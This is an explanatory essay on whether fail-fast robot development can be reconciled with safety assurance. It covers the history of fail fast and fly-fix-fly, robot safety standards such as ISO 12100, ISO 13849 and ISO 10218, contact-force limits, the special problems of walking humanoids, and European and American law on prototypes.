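# Can "fail fast" robotics development be reconciled with safety certification?

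## What do "fail fast" and "safety assurance" mean, and where do they conflict?

"Fail fast" means developing products through frequent, cheap trials. A team builds a rough version, tries it, and uses what it learns from the failures to build the next one. Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence, before and during use, that the risk from a machine is acceptable. Robot makers need both because they learn much of what they know about walking, grasping and lifting from machines that fall over or drop things, and they hope to sell such machines to factories and warehouses where people work within reach of them.

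### Where "fail fast" comes from

"Fail fast" had a narrow meaning in computing before it became a slogan. *Background on "fail fast"* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, follows Wikipedia in tracing the phrase to a June 1985 report by Jim Gray of Tandem, a company that made fault-tolerant computers. Gray wanted every software module either to work correctly or to detect its own fault, signal the failure and stop. Stopping did little harm if a second copy was ready to take over. Shore's 2004 column for programmers, *Fail Fast*, gave related advice for ordinary software. A program that fails immediately and visibly starts with as many bugs as one that works around its own errors, but programmers find most of them far more easily.

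Entrepreneurs use "fail fast" differently. By failure they mean a trial that did not work out, such as a product nobody bought. *"Fail fast, fail often" (business adage)*, a collection of dated quotations, quotes an educator named Burkhardt recommending the motto at a congress on mathematics teaching, in a volume that also dates from 1985. By 2000 an e-commerce expert at Northwestern University was teaching it to executives, and in 2014 a Guardian reporter thought it was probably Silicon Valley's most striking mantra. More careful advocates add that the failure has to be cheap. One executive in the same collection wrote in 2006 that the key was to minimise the risk while testing the opportunity.

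The older meaning, to stop if something is wrong, is close to what a safety engineer would ask of a robot, while the start-up meaning is to keep trying things. Robot developers mostly work in the start-up sense. Boston Dynamics' *Build it, break it, fix it*, an article about an older, hydraulic version of the company's Atlas humanoid, describes a day of filming on an obstacle course. The company had four of the robots and kept two clean for demonstrations, while the other two took most of the falls. In the first four runs, a robot fell twice while vaulting a beam. On the fifth, a hose burst at the knee and the 190-pound (86 kg) machine collapsed. A technician found a dent in the hose, possibly from an earlier fall, and cut a new length in a few minutes. After each run, the engineers read the robots' logs and adjusted the code.

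Simulation has since made the cycle much shorter. Oitzman (2026), in *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha*, reported that the London start-up Humanoid went from concept to working prototype in seven months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. Its engineers compared six leg designs in simulation before they built any. They can also train a new control policy (the learned program that turns sensor readings into movements) and run it on a physical robot within about 24 hours. The company wants its robots in customers' operations early to gather performance data. Other firms accept that early products will have faults. In PwC's interview *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world*, Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics said that a new product would have problems the company had not anticipated or had not had time to fix, and that the remedy was to be honest with the customer about what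 works.

### Fly-fix-fly and the missile silos

Safety engineering also has a trial-and-error tradition. *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of a textbook, explains that designers before the 1940s generally tried to control obvious hazards in the first design and corrected the rest as they appeared in testing or use. In aviation, this approach was called "fly-fix-fly". A new aircraft flew until it showed a problem or crashed, then engineers fixed the problem and the aircraft flew again. According to the chapter, this worked best with low, slow aircraft.

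Learning from failure could be quite disciplined. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes how investigators reconstructed the cause of an accident, engineers acted to keep it from recurring, and the lesson eventually became part of standards, codes of practice and regulations. On this account, a good part of any safety code is a record of earlier accidents, so certification and learning from failure may be less opposed than they seem.

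Intercontinental ballistic missiles ended the tradition, at least for the American military. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and pilots got most of the blame. The Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s had no pilots to blame. They used a great deal of new technology and were built under intense political pressure, and no one was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each designer was responsible for one part, and problems where parts connected went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational.

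Leveson takes the individual accidents from an Air Force handbook. In one silo, the designers had sized the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it, still fuelled, after an exercise. On the first attempt, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped and exploded, turning a 40-foot-wide silo into a hole of about 100 feet. At another silo, the crew continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, although oxygen levels pointed to a catastrophe, and the resulting fire destroyed a missile. Elsewhere, a single hydraulic fault let a 120-ton door fall, killing five people. The repairs investigators found necessary were so expensive that the government retired the whole weapon and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service.

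Fly-fix-fly was reasonably good at preventing repeat accidents. The Department of Defense concluded that relying on it was too expensive for missiles and unacceptable where nuclear weapons were involved, because even one accident could not be tolerated. The Air Force issued its first specification for "system safety" in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. Engineers would now look for hazards from the earliest concept onwards and design them out, or control them, before anything flew.

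This lesson was not applied everywhere. Leveson gives the later example of a Titan IV rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. The programme's risk analysis had covered only problems seen on earlier launches, so it rated the generation of software constants, a critical factor in the loss, as low risk. The satellite and launcher together cost more than $1.2 billion.

Leveson thinks commercial aviation was right to keep fly-fix-fly. Makers of airliners identify hazards in advance, give each component a reliability target, and add redundancy so that one failure does not bring the aircraft down. They then modify designs to remove the causes of past accidents. Learning from accidents this way works because airliner designs change slowly, so a lesson from one aircraft still applies to the next. Leveson adds that when manufacturers introduced new technology, such as fly-by-wire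 controls and electronic cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots made different kinds of errors. The white paper gives no figures for that rise, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

In *Safety-III*, a paper mainly about healthcare, Leveson argues that purely reactive safety has never been the prevailing approach in any industry. Even early aircraft designers began by controlling the hazards they could see, so the break between reactive and preventive safety was not entirely clean. Leveson also argues that designers learn from failure how to do better, and that a run of success mostly breeds overconfidence because people lower their estimate of the risk when the risk itself hasn't changed. Safety engineers therefore disagree with fail fast less than it seems. They also want to learn from failures, but they object to waiting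 for an accident to find out about a hazard that analysis could have found.

Leveson's comparison depends on how fast a design changes and how bad the first accident can be. A robot whose controller can change overnight changes at least as fast as the missiles did, and probably faster. Its first accident would be less severe, since an arm that hits someone can kill that person but will not destroy a silo. Robot developers therefore have more room for trial and error than the missile engineers had, provided failed trials do not injure people.

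### The basic concepts, applied to a warehouse arm

Suppose a robot arm bolted to a warehouse floor lifts boxes from a pallet onto a conveyor, next to an aisle that workers use.

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, such as the swinging arm or a heavy box held above head height. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The arm is the same hazard in a locked cage as beside a busy aisle, but the risk is much lower in the cage.

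Suppose the maker reduces the risk by fitting a laser scanner that monitors the floor and stops the arm when someone comes near. Stopping the arm in this way is a *safety function*. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), uses the term for a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Standards grade how reliable such a function must be, from a to e in one widely used scheme.

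The scanner has to bring the arm into a *safe state*, a condition in which the machine does no harm. For a fixed arm this is usually standstill, with the brakes on and the gripper still closed on its box. For other machines, shutting down can be dangerous. Leveson points out that operators can shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, but a crew often cannot shut down an aircraft's systems in flight. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) explains that a humanoid needs active control to stay upright, so cutting its power may drop it on whoever is beside it. One alternative is to change posture, as with the Agility Robotics machine that Tangermann (2026) described in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, which kneels when a person comes round the corner.

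*Verification* checks that a system meets its written requirements. If the requirement is that the arm stops within half a second of the scanner detecting a person, engineers can time it. *Validation* checks that the system, built to those requirements, is safe and suitable in actual use. Half a second may be too long at the speed people walk down that aisle, or workers may crouch behind the pallet where the scanner cannot detect them. The Atlas silo lift shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. Its designers had considered only raising a fuelled missile, so a test against that requirement alone would not have covered lowering one.

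A *safety case* gathers all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the arm is safe enough for a stated use. It covers only that use, so an argument about sealed cartons and trained staff does not apply to a shop floor with children in it.

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines *certification* more narrowly, as written assurance by an independent body. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration instead, a distinction that Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation* takes from the international vocabulary of conformity assessment. The Regulation defines the CE mark on machinery sold in Europe as a mark by which the manufacturer indicates conformity,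 though it is often mistaken for a certificate. For some listed categories of machine, however, the law prescribes specific assessment procedures.

Neither kind of statement makes a machine safe. Leveson's white paper reprints an anecdote about the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration after a DC-10 crashed near Paris. When an interviewer asked how he could still consider the aircraft's baggage door safe after it had failed in that crash and in an earlier accident in Ontario, he replied in earnest, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

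### Failing at the task and failing to protect

"Fail fast" uses "fail" for two different events. If a robot arm drops a box, it has failed at its task. If the scanner misses a worker and the arm keeps moving, it has failed to protect a person. Either failure can occur without the other. When an arm halts because its scanner misidentified a shadow as a leg, the task fails but the protection works. An arm that sets its box down in the right place, but on someone's hand, has completed its task and failed to protect that person.

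System safety depends on this distinction. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety*, written for NASA's engineers, states that some hazards arise without any component failing, and that many failures create no hazard. Its example of the first is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost although each component worked as specified, because the landing-leg sensors and the software that shut down the descent engines interacted badly. Whether a failure counts as a protective failure also depends on where the machine is, since dropping a box on an empty floor is only a nuisance unless someone's foot is under it.

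The acceptable failure rate is much higher for the robot's task than for its protective functions. An arm that drops one box in a thousand may well be worth buying. But if the scanner misses one person in a thousand, and workers step into the arm's reach fifty times a shift, it will miss somebody about once every twenty shifts. Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian robot maker Generative Bionics, draws the same contrast in the Robotics & Automation News interview, between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. Trial and error improves average performance quickly because the team can learn from every dropped box. Protective failures are rarer, and a team that waits for them to happen will be learning from injuries. It can provoke them in tests, for instance by pushing a dummy into the scanner's field, but only in the situations it has thought of.

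### Where a robot can fail

How much a failure costs, and who pays for it, depends on where it happens. Four places matter.

Humanoid's engineers can try and discard a leg design or control policy in simulation without building or damaging any hardware, and a simulated fall uses only some computing time. However, the reliability of what they learn depends on how accurately the simulation models physics and people.

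In a fenced laboratory, failures damage the robot itself. Atlas's burst hose is close to the ideal case for failing fast, because there were spare robots, and technicians were on hand to make the repair within the hour. Testing in a laboratory can reveal unexpected physical problems, such as a hose weakened by a fall the week before, but not how untrained bystanders behave.

In a supervised trial among people, the robot operates in a real workplace while staff watch it and can intervene. It encounters situations nobody planned for, and someone can be injured if a safeguard fails. Generative Bionics plans its first tests with the shipbuilder Fincantieri in a working shipyard in early 2027.

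The last place is the fleet in service, where many copies work without a developer beside them and every copy has the same design faults. The Atlas F missiles were already in service when they began to explode, which is why the remedy was to scrap the fleet.

Fail fast and safety assurance hardly conflict in the first two places. They may even help each other there, since Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions affecting safety are made early in a project, when changes are still cheap. The conflict starts when people come within the robot's reach.

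To fail fast, developers must be free to change the robot after each failure, and they must test it in surroundings varied enough to produce failures they did not foresee. This conflicts with safety assurance, which needs a stable design because evidence describes the version it was gathered from. Assurance also needs that evidence before anyone is exposed to the robot.

The warehouse arm shows both halves of the problem. Suppose a new policy, trained overnight, moves boxes faster by swinging the arm wider and at higher speed. The scanner still triggers a stop at the distance engineers measured for the slower arm, and that distance is now too short. The team also doesn't know how workers will lean in to free a jammed box until some of them do it next to a moving arm, but an assessor wants to know beforehand.

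## What do robot safety standards accept as a test?

Robot safety standards accept calculations, circuit diagrams, inspections and measurements as evidence, as well as physical trials, so an assessor can judge whether the warehouse arm is safe before anyone leans in beside it. The standards leave designers free to change a machine as often as they like before people use it, but it matters a great deal which version someone tested and what they recorded.

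ISO sorts machinery safety standards into three types. Type A standards give principles for all machines, type B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as the reliability of control systems, and type C standards cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots. Designers normally start from the type C standard for their machine. Walking robots for factories do not have one yet, so their makers rely more on type A and B standards than makers of fixed arms do.

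### The loop in ISO 12100

ISO 12100, the type A standard, describes a repeated process of assessing and reducing risk. The designer first sets the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it, how much space it needs and how long its parts last. The designer then lists the hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates the risk of each. The likelihood of harm depends on how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment.

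The designer must reduce risk in a fixed order. Suppose the warehouse arm could crush a hand against the conveyor. The designer first tries to change the design, perhaps by moving the conveyor so the arm can't trap a hand against it, or by fitting a weaker motor. Safeguards such as a fence or the laser scanner come second, to reduce the risk that remains. Warnings, training and the manual come last, and the designer may not rely on a warning sticker for a hazard that a design change could have removed.

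After each step, the designer also checks whether the measure has created a new hazard. A fence keeps passers-by away from the arm, but it may leave a narrow space where the arm can pin a technician who has gone inside to clear a jam. The designer then has to assess the new layout.

Much of this resembles fail-fast development. The main difference is that a development team stops changing the robot when it does the job well enough, while a designer following ISO 12100 stops when every identified risk is acceptably low. Most iterations of the ISO 12100 loop also happen on paper, where mistakes can't injure anyone. The designer keeps a written record of the hazards, the assumptions and data behind each estimate, the measures chosen and the risks that remain. Laboratory failures can go straight into that record. For example, if the arm throws a box in a fenced test, the team can add that hazard.

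ISO applies the same sequence to individual hazards in its standard for robots that work outside factories, such as cleaning, delivery and home-help machines. In the 2024 draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which revises ISO 13482, most hazards have clauses on inherently safe design, safeguarding and information for use, followed by one on verification and validation. The draft uses this layout for the robot's shape, start-up, navigation and "autonomous decisions and actions". A maker therefore needs separate evidence for each hazard. Developers who change the navigation software can keep their existing evidence about sharp edges, provided they can show that the change does not affect that hazard.

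### How reliable must a stop be?

If the designer relies on a scanner to stop the arm, somebody has to decide how often the scanner system may fail. ISO 13849-1, a type B standard, defines five grades for this, from a to e, called *performance levels* (PL). The level a function needs depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could usually avoid the harm. An arm that can cause serious injury beside a busy aisle needs PL d if workers can usually step back in time and PL e if they cannot.

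Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect, as when a relay welds shut and the motor keeps its power.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | One dangerous failure per this many years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 |
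| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 |

News reports often give these rates as percentages, which makes them hard to compare. For example, heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives PL d as 0.00001 to 0.0001 per cent per hour, the same band as in the table.

The designer of the control system establishes PL d by calculation from the circuit and the parts list, because doing so by running one robot would take a few centuries. The calculation accounts for how long each component typically lasts before it fails dangerously, whether a second channel can still stop the arm if the first fails, what share of faults the system detects by itself, and whether a single cause, such as a voltage spike, could disable both channels. The designer records the inputs and the result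 so that others can check them.

This only works if suppliers publish good failure data. Patrick Sobalvarro ran Veo Robotics, which developed sensing systems to let people work near large industrial robot arms. *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023) reports his complaint that some components do not come with very good failure-rate data.

A performance level applies to a safety function and gives little information about the rest of the robot. Two arms may both have a PL d emergency stop even if one moves twice as fast and carries a knife. The PFH figure also doesn't cover design mistakes. If an engineer sets the scanner to watch the wrong patch of floor, it will fail every time to protect people in the area it should cover, however reliable its electronics are. ISO 13849-1 addresses such mistakes through validation and rules for developing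 safety software.

### Breaking things on purpose

ISO 13849-2 describes how to validate the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 incorporated much of this material. Engineers begin with a plan that states what they will check, how, and what result would count as a pass. They then analyse the design against lists of known faults, such as broken wires, short circuits and stuck valves, and run tests where analysis is not enough.

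In many of these tests, an engineer deliberately causes a fault. For example, the engineer disconnects one of the scanner's two signal wires while the arm is moving and checks that the arm stops and will not restart. The engineer may then short two contacts together or hold a relay closed. The equipment should be as close as possible to its final configuration, with covers and connected devices in place. The test record includes the tester's name, the date, the conditions, the procedure, the equipment and the result.

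ISO 13849-2 calls for validation by people who did not design the system, though they may work for the same company. An outside laboratory is needed only if the law or a customer requires one, or if the maker wants a certificate.

A developer could run the same fault tests every night, much as many good software teams do. A validation test differs from an ordinary fail-fast trial mostly in its paperwork. For a validation test, the engineers write down the expected result beforehand, know exactly which version they are testing, and keep the result even if it is bad. An exploratory trial usually has no pass mark, because the team is trying to find out what will happen. It can show that a design is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that the design is safe.

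Veo's experience gives some idea of how much work outside certification takes. The company began selling its FreeMove system in 2019, and large manufacturers then asked for a safety-certified version. Sobalvarro told Contreras that this took an engineering team of 35 another two years. Veo kept its research code out of the certified version, which it wrote from scratch so that the engineers understood how each part could fail. Afterwards, the testing company TÜV Rheinland carried out a maintenance review every time Veo changed its software.

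This is one executive's account, and FreeMove was an unusually demanding case because the product's only purpose was to protect people. A robot maker that buys a certified scanner and a certified safety controller avoids much of that work. Still, a team that releases a new version each night could not have the whole robot reviewed after every software change.

### Testing the robot, then testing the installation

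ISO 10218 is the type C standard for industrial robots. Part 1 applies to the company that makes the robot, and Part 2 applies to the *integrator*, the company that adds a gripper, conveyor and safeguards to turn the robot into a working installation. The current edition, whose American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, dates from 2025 and replaced one from 2011. In May 2023, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, the American trade body for robotics, told Contreras that the participants hoped to publish the new edition by the end of that year.

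Under Part 1, the robot maker uses a suitable method to show that its model meets each requirement. Some requirements call only for a visual inspection or a review of circuit diagrams, and others for a practical test or a measurement. For example, the maker measures the robot's stopping time and distance at different speeds, loads and arm extensions. The maker includes the results in the buyer's documents, and the integrator uses them to decide how far from the arm the scanner must detect a person.

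The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes. Class I covers only small, slow and weak robots, and the maker has to measure a robot's maximum force to show that it qualifies. All other robots fall into Class II, which has stricter requirements for safety functions.

Under Part 2, the integrator tests the complete installation where people will use it, or as near to that as possible. A certificate for the arm cannot replace this test, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. Franklin makes the same point about "collaborative robots", the usual name for arms that share a space with people, arguing that "collaborative" describes the application and that a large industrial arm can be used collaboratively if it has the right safety functions and programming.

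Under this division of labour, the robot maker's evidence is still valid after the overnight change to the warehouse arm, because the arm itself is the same and its stopping distances at full speed are already on file. But the integrator's evidence is no longer valid if it was based on the old, slower movement.

### A worked example: touching someone's chest

Some installations have no fence because the arm moves slowly enough for contact to be tolerable. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits on this contact for each part of the body, and ISO merged its contents into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The robot may press on the chest with up to 140 newtons if the person is trapped against something, or 280 newtons, about the weight of a 28 kg object, in a brief knock from which the person can recoil. The limits are meant to keep contact around the onset of pain rather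 than injury. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults, and children and frail people may well need lower limits.

The specification converts a force into a speed by treating the chest as a spring between two masses. The spring has a stiffness *k* of 25 newtons per millimetre. One mass is the body behind the spring, which is 40 kg. The other is the robot's *effective mass*, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it carries, including the gripper.

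When the two masses meet at a relative speed *v*, the energy that goes into squeezing the spring is ½*μv*². Here *μ* is the *reduced mass*, which is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. A spring pushing back with force *F* has stored an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

An arm with 20 kg of moving parts, carrying a gripper and box that together weigh 5 kg, has an effective mass of 20/2 + 5 = 15 kg, so *μ* = (40 × 15) / 55, or about 10.9 kg. With *F* = 280 N and *k* = 25,000 N/m, the permitted speed is about 0.54 metres per second, roughly a slow walking pace.

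If the customer switches to heavier boxes, so that the gripper and box together weigh 10 kg, the effective mass rises to 20 kg, *μ* rises to about 13.3 kg, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.49 metres per second. If nobody changes the program, the arm will keep moving at its old speed, and a collision will put a peak force of about 310 newtons on the chest, which exceeds the limit.

The effect of extra mass levels off, because a person who is free to move gets pushed along. By this formula, even an enormously heavy robot could touch a chest at 0.28 metres per second. A sharp corner may matter more than a heavy box, because the specification also limits pressure. For a brief knock on the breastbone, the limit is 240 newtons per square centimetre. If the contact patch is smaller than about 1.2 square centimetres, the arm will exceed that limit before its force reaches 280 newtons.

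Engineers use the formula to pick a starting speed. The integrator then drives the arm, with its real gripper, load and program, into an instrument whose spring and padding imitate the relevant part of the body. The integrator repeats this at each place where contact could happen according to the risk assessment, and records the force, pressure and speed each time. Because the test uses the real gripper and load, a new gripper or a heavier load calls for a new test.

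Contact testing is harder when a learned policy controls the robot. With a fixed program, an integrator can list the points where the arm might hit someone and test each one. A policy that generates its own path may reach the same shelf in many ways, and retraining may introduce paths that nobody has tested. The earlier measurements remain useful only if something other than the policy limits the arm's speed and force.

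### Why walking robots fit badly

Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A Category 1 stop slows the machine under power and then cuts the power, and a Category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine stops. Any of the three will work for the warehouse arm, provided the brakes hold, but a two-legged robot will fall if it loses power.

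A falling robot could far exceed the contact limits. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg can be modelled as a uniform rod that topples about its foot. The top of the rod has an effective mass of 20 kg, the same as the arm with the heavier load, so the limit for a brief knock on the chest is again about 0.49 metres per second. By the time the rod has tipped 30 degrees, its top is moving at about 2.6 metres per second, more than five times that limit, and is still at about the height of an adult's shoulders. A real robot would bend and flail, so the figure is only a rough guide. ISO/TS 15066 gives no acceptable force for a brief knock to the skull or face, so there is no equivalent speed limit to calculate for a robot that falls on somebody's head.

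Keeping the power on avoids the fall but creates another problem. On a fixed arm, the emergency stop is a button, a safety controller and some brakes, and developers can rewrite the arm's motion program every night without touching any of them. On a biped, a safe stop also needs the balance controller to keep working until the robot has knelt or sat down. If a learned policy does the balancing, it becomes part of the safety function. It is also the part that developers change most often, and suppliers don't list dangerous failure rates for neural networks. This seems to me the most serious conflict between fail fast and the present standards, because the function that most needs stable evidence then depends on software that keeps changing.

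Existing safety standards were not written for humanoid robots and do not fully cover them. A proposal for a new standard, circulated in 2025 by the British manufacturing technology trade association MTA, describes the limits of the current ones. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving about. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482 does not apply in industrial settings. None of the three therefore fully covers a humanoid carrying boxes across a factory floor, although companies already use such robots, according to the proposal. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM says that existing standards also fail to account for untrained users. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that they suit static, isolated machines better than ones that work alongside people.

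### The standards on the way

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so a humanoid that a person always steers remotely would fall outside it. A second part, on integrating these robots into working installations, is to follow.

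In June 2026 the document was a committee draft, an early stage, and ISO had begun consulting the committee on it. Once the committee agrees on the text, the draft international standard needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft must then pass another vote at the same threshold (ISO, 2026). Novanta, a component maker that sits in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The delay to ISO 10218 suggests that this date is optimistic. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe.

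According to Novanta, the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so that the standard remains usable as AI-based control changes. Fail-fast developers should welcome this, since a standard that prescribed a particular balance controller would prevent them from changing it. But manufacturers that choose their own method must also produce their own argument that it works, and an assessor has less to compare it with.

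The revised ISO 13482, for service robots, is much further along. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French trade magazine's guide, reported in September that the standard was still unpublished. Intertek, the testing company that published *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so publication may be close or have just happened.

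The revision will help makers of humanoids for shops or homes, but perhaps not much with balance. The 2024 draft has about five pages on robots that tip over while travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something, but its clause on stability control as a safety function fills only a fraction of a page. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the European version of the same draft, covers robots with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope. That could matter for a general-purpose humanoid, although the draft still excludes industrial robots that ISO 10218 covers.

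ISO is also working on a type B standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, for requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was still a working draft when its comment period closed, and it excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers.

China is moving quickly to write its own mandatory standards for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), which invited comments from 3 to 9 December on nine proposed mandatory standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua report by 周 and 张 (2026), names two more, on mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. These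 are proposals to start writing standards, so developers cannot test a robot against them yet.

The Chinese humanoid standards written so far mostly concern ability. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists six that take effect on 1 April 2027, covering general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation testing platforms. The perception standard is voluntary and should make products easier to compare, but a robot could score well on it and still be unsafe to stand beside. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (闫, 2026) reports a draft ministry plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, with safety governance among the subjects.

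### What a maker can rely on now

Until the new standards arrive, the maker of a walking robot can still work through ISO 12100, grade each safety function under ISO 13849-1 and validate it. It can also borrow from ISO 10218 where the hazard is the same, such as an arm pinching a hand. But it has no agreed way to address the hazards specific to walking, above all falling. This is also a legal disadvantage in Europe, where products that follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A maker without such a standard has to make the whole case for compliance itself.

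The American company Agility Robotics makes the humanoid robot Digit. Its *Built for the Real World* says that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop to provide functional safety, and that early industrial deployments, including one at Amazon in 2023, taught the company what factories require. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists later additions: a Category 1 stop, an emergency stop button on the robot, a safety controller whose functions meet PL d, and a protected communication link between devices. Agility also proposed the ISO standard for dynamically stable robots and is helping to write it, although its own robots will have to meet it.

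The company now wants Digit to detect people reliably. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for this, says the two firms will check Digit's safety software and AI components against ISO 13849, IEC 61508 (the general functional safety standard) and ISO/IEC TR 5469 (a technical report on AI in safety functions). An outside body would then do the final certification. This is only a supplier's plan, but it shows that a maker can assemble recognised criteria without waiting for ISO 25785-1.

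Those criteria cover only part of the danger. A PL d controller makes it very likely that a stop command will get through, but it does not show that Digit will stay upright while stopping, or that the detection system will recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet. For those hazards, the maker has to supply its own tests and justify why they are sufficient, or keep people farther away than the robot can fall.

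## Who may stand near a robot that has not been certified?

In Europe, the United States and Japan, an engineer may stand near an uncertified robot if the employer has dealt with the danger. Product law governs machines that someone sells or puts to work, but developers have to be near a robot long before that. Until then, workplace law provides most of their protection, and it covers half-built prototypes as well as finished machines.

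### Prototypes in European law

The European Union's machinery regulation does not apply to machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". The Machinery Directive, which the regulation replaces, has the same exclusion. In its guide to the directive, the European Commission interprets the exclusion as covering equipment that a laboratory builds for a particular research project and stops using when the project ends, but not machines kept there permanently for general research. The legislators probably had in mind something close to an experimental humanoid falling off a beam in its maker's own laboratory, but the exclusion would not cover the same robot on a customer's loading dock.

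Outside the laboratory, a developer's obligations depend largely on whether anyone has put the robot into service, which means using it in the EU for its intended purpose for the first time. A company that builds a robot and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer even if the robot is only for the company's own use. Lending the robot to a customer doesn't avoid the obligations either, because supplying a machine in the course of business counts as making it available on the market, even if the supply is free.

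The regulation does not define a pilot as a separate category. If the warehouse arm spends a month moving empty boxes in a roped-off corner, its maker can argue that this is still a test. That argument becomes hard to defend once the arm is loading real orders, even if both companies call the project a trial.

At trade fairs, an exhibitor may display a machine that does not comply if a visible sign states that it does not comply and will not go on the market until it does. An exhibitor who demonstrates the machine must also take adequate measures to protect people. A humanoid that dances for a crowd therefore needs a sign and, in practice, a barrier or some distance from the crowd.

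Workplace law fills much of the remaining gap. The EU's 1989 framework directive requires employers to assess the risks to their workers and take steps to prevent harm. A 2009 directive requires work equipment to suit the job, and a competent person must inspect it before first use if its safety depends on how it is installed. Member states may add their own rules, provided these do not allow modifications that are incompatible with the machinery regulation. So a robot maker is responsible for the safety of its test engineers, and a warehouse operator for that of its pickers, whatever the machine's legal status.

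### American workplaces and single machines

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general standards, such as the one on disconnecting and locking off a machine's power before repairs, and on the General Duty Clause of the 1970 law that created the agency. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An OSHA presentation covers citations under this clause after robot accidents, and describes a robot that completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

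An employer can hardly claim not to know about a hazard described in its own industry's standards. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's technical manual, refers inspectors to the American robot standard throughout, though it still cites the 2012 edition. But the general duty clause protects employees, so an investor touring the laboratory would have to rely mostly on ordinary negligence law.

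OSHA also generally requires a recognised testing laboratory, such as UL or Intertek, to approve electrical equipment used in American workplaces. Laboratories normally certify a design and then inspect the factory that makes it, which is a lot of work for a few prototypes that are still changing. A laboratory can instead send an engineer to do a *field evaluation* of a single machine where it stands. The engineer checks the wiring, grounding and protective devices, runs tests that do not damage the machine, and labels that one unit if it passes. For equipment built for a particular customer, OSHA also allows the manufacturer to determine for itself that the equipment is safe, using test data that the employer keeps for inspectors.

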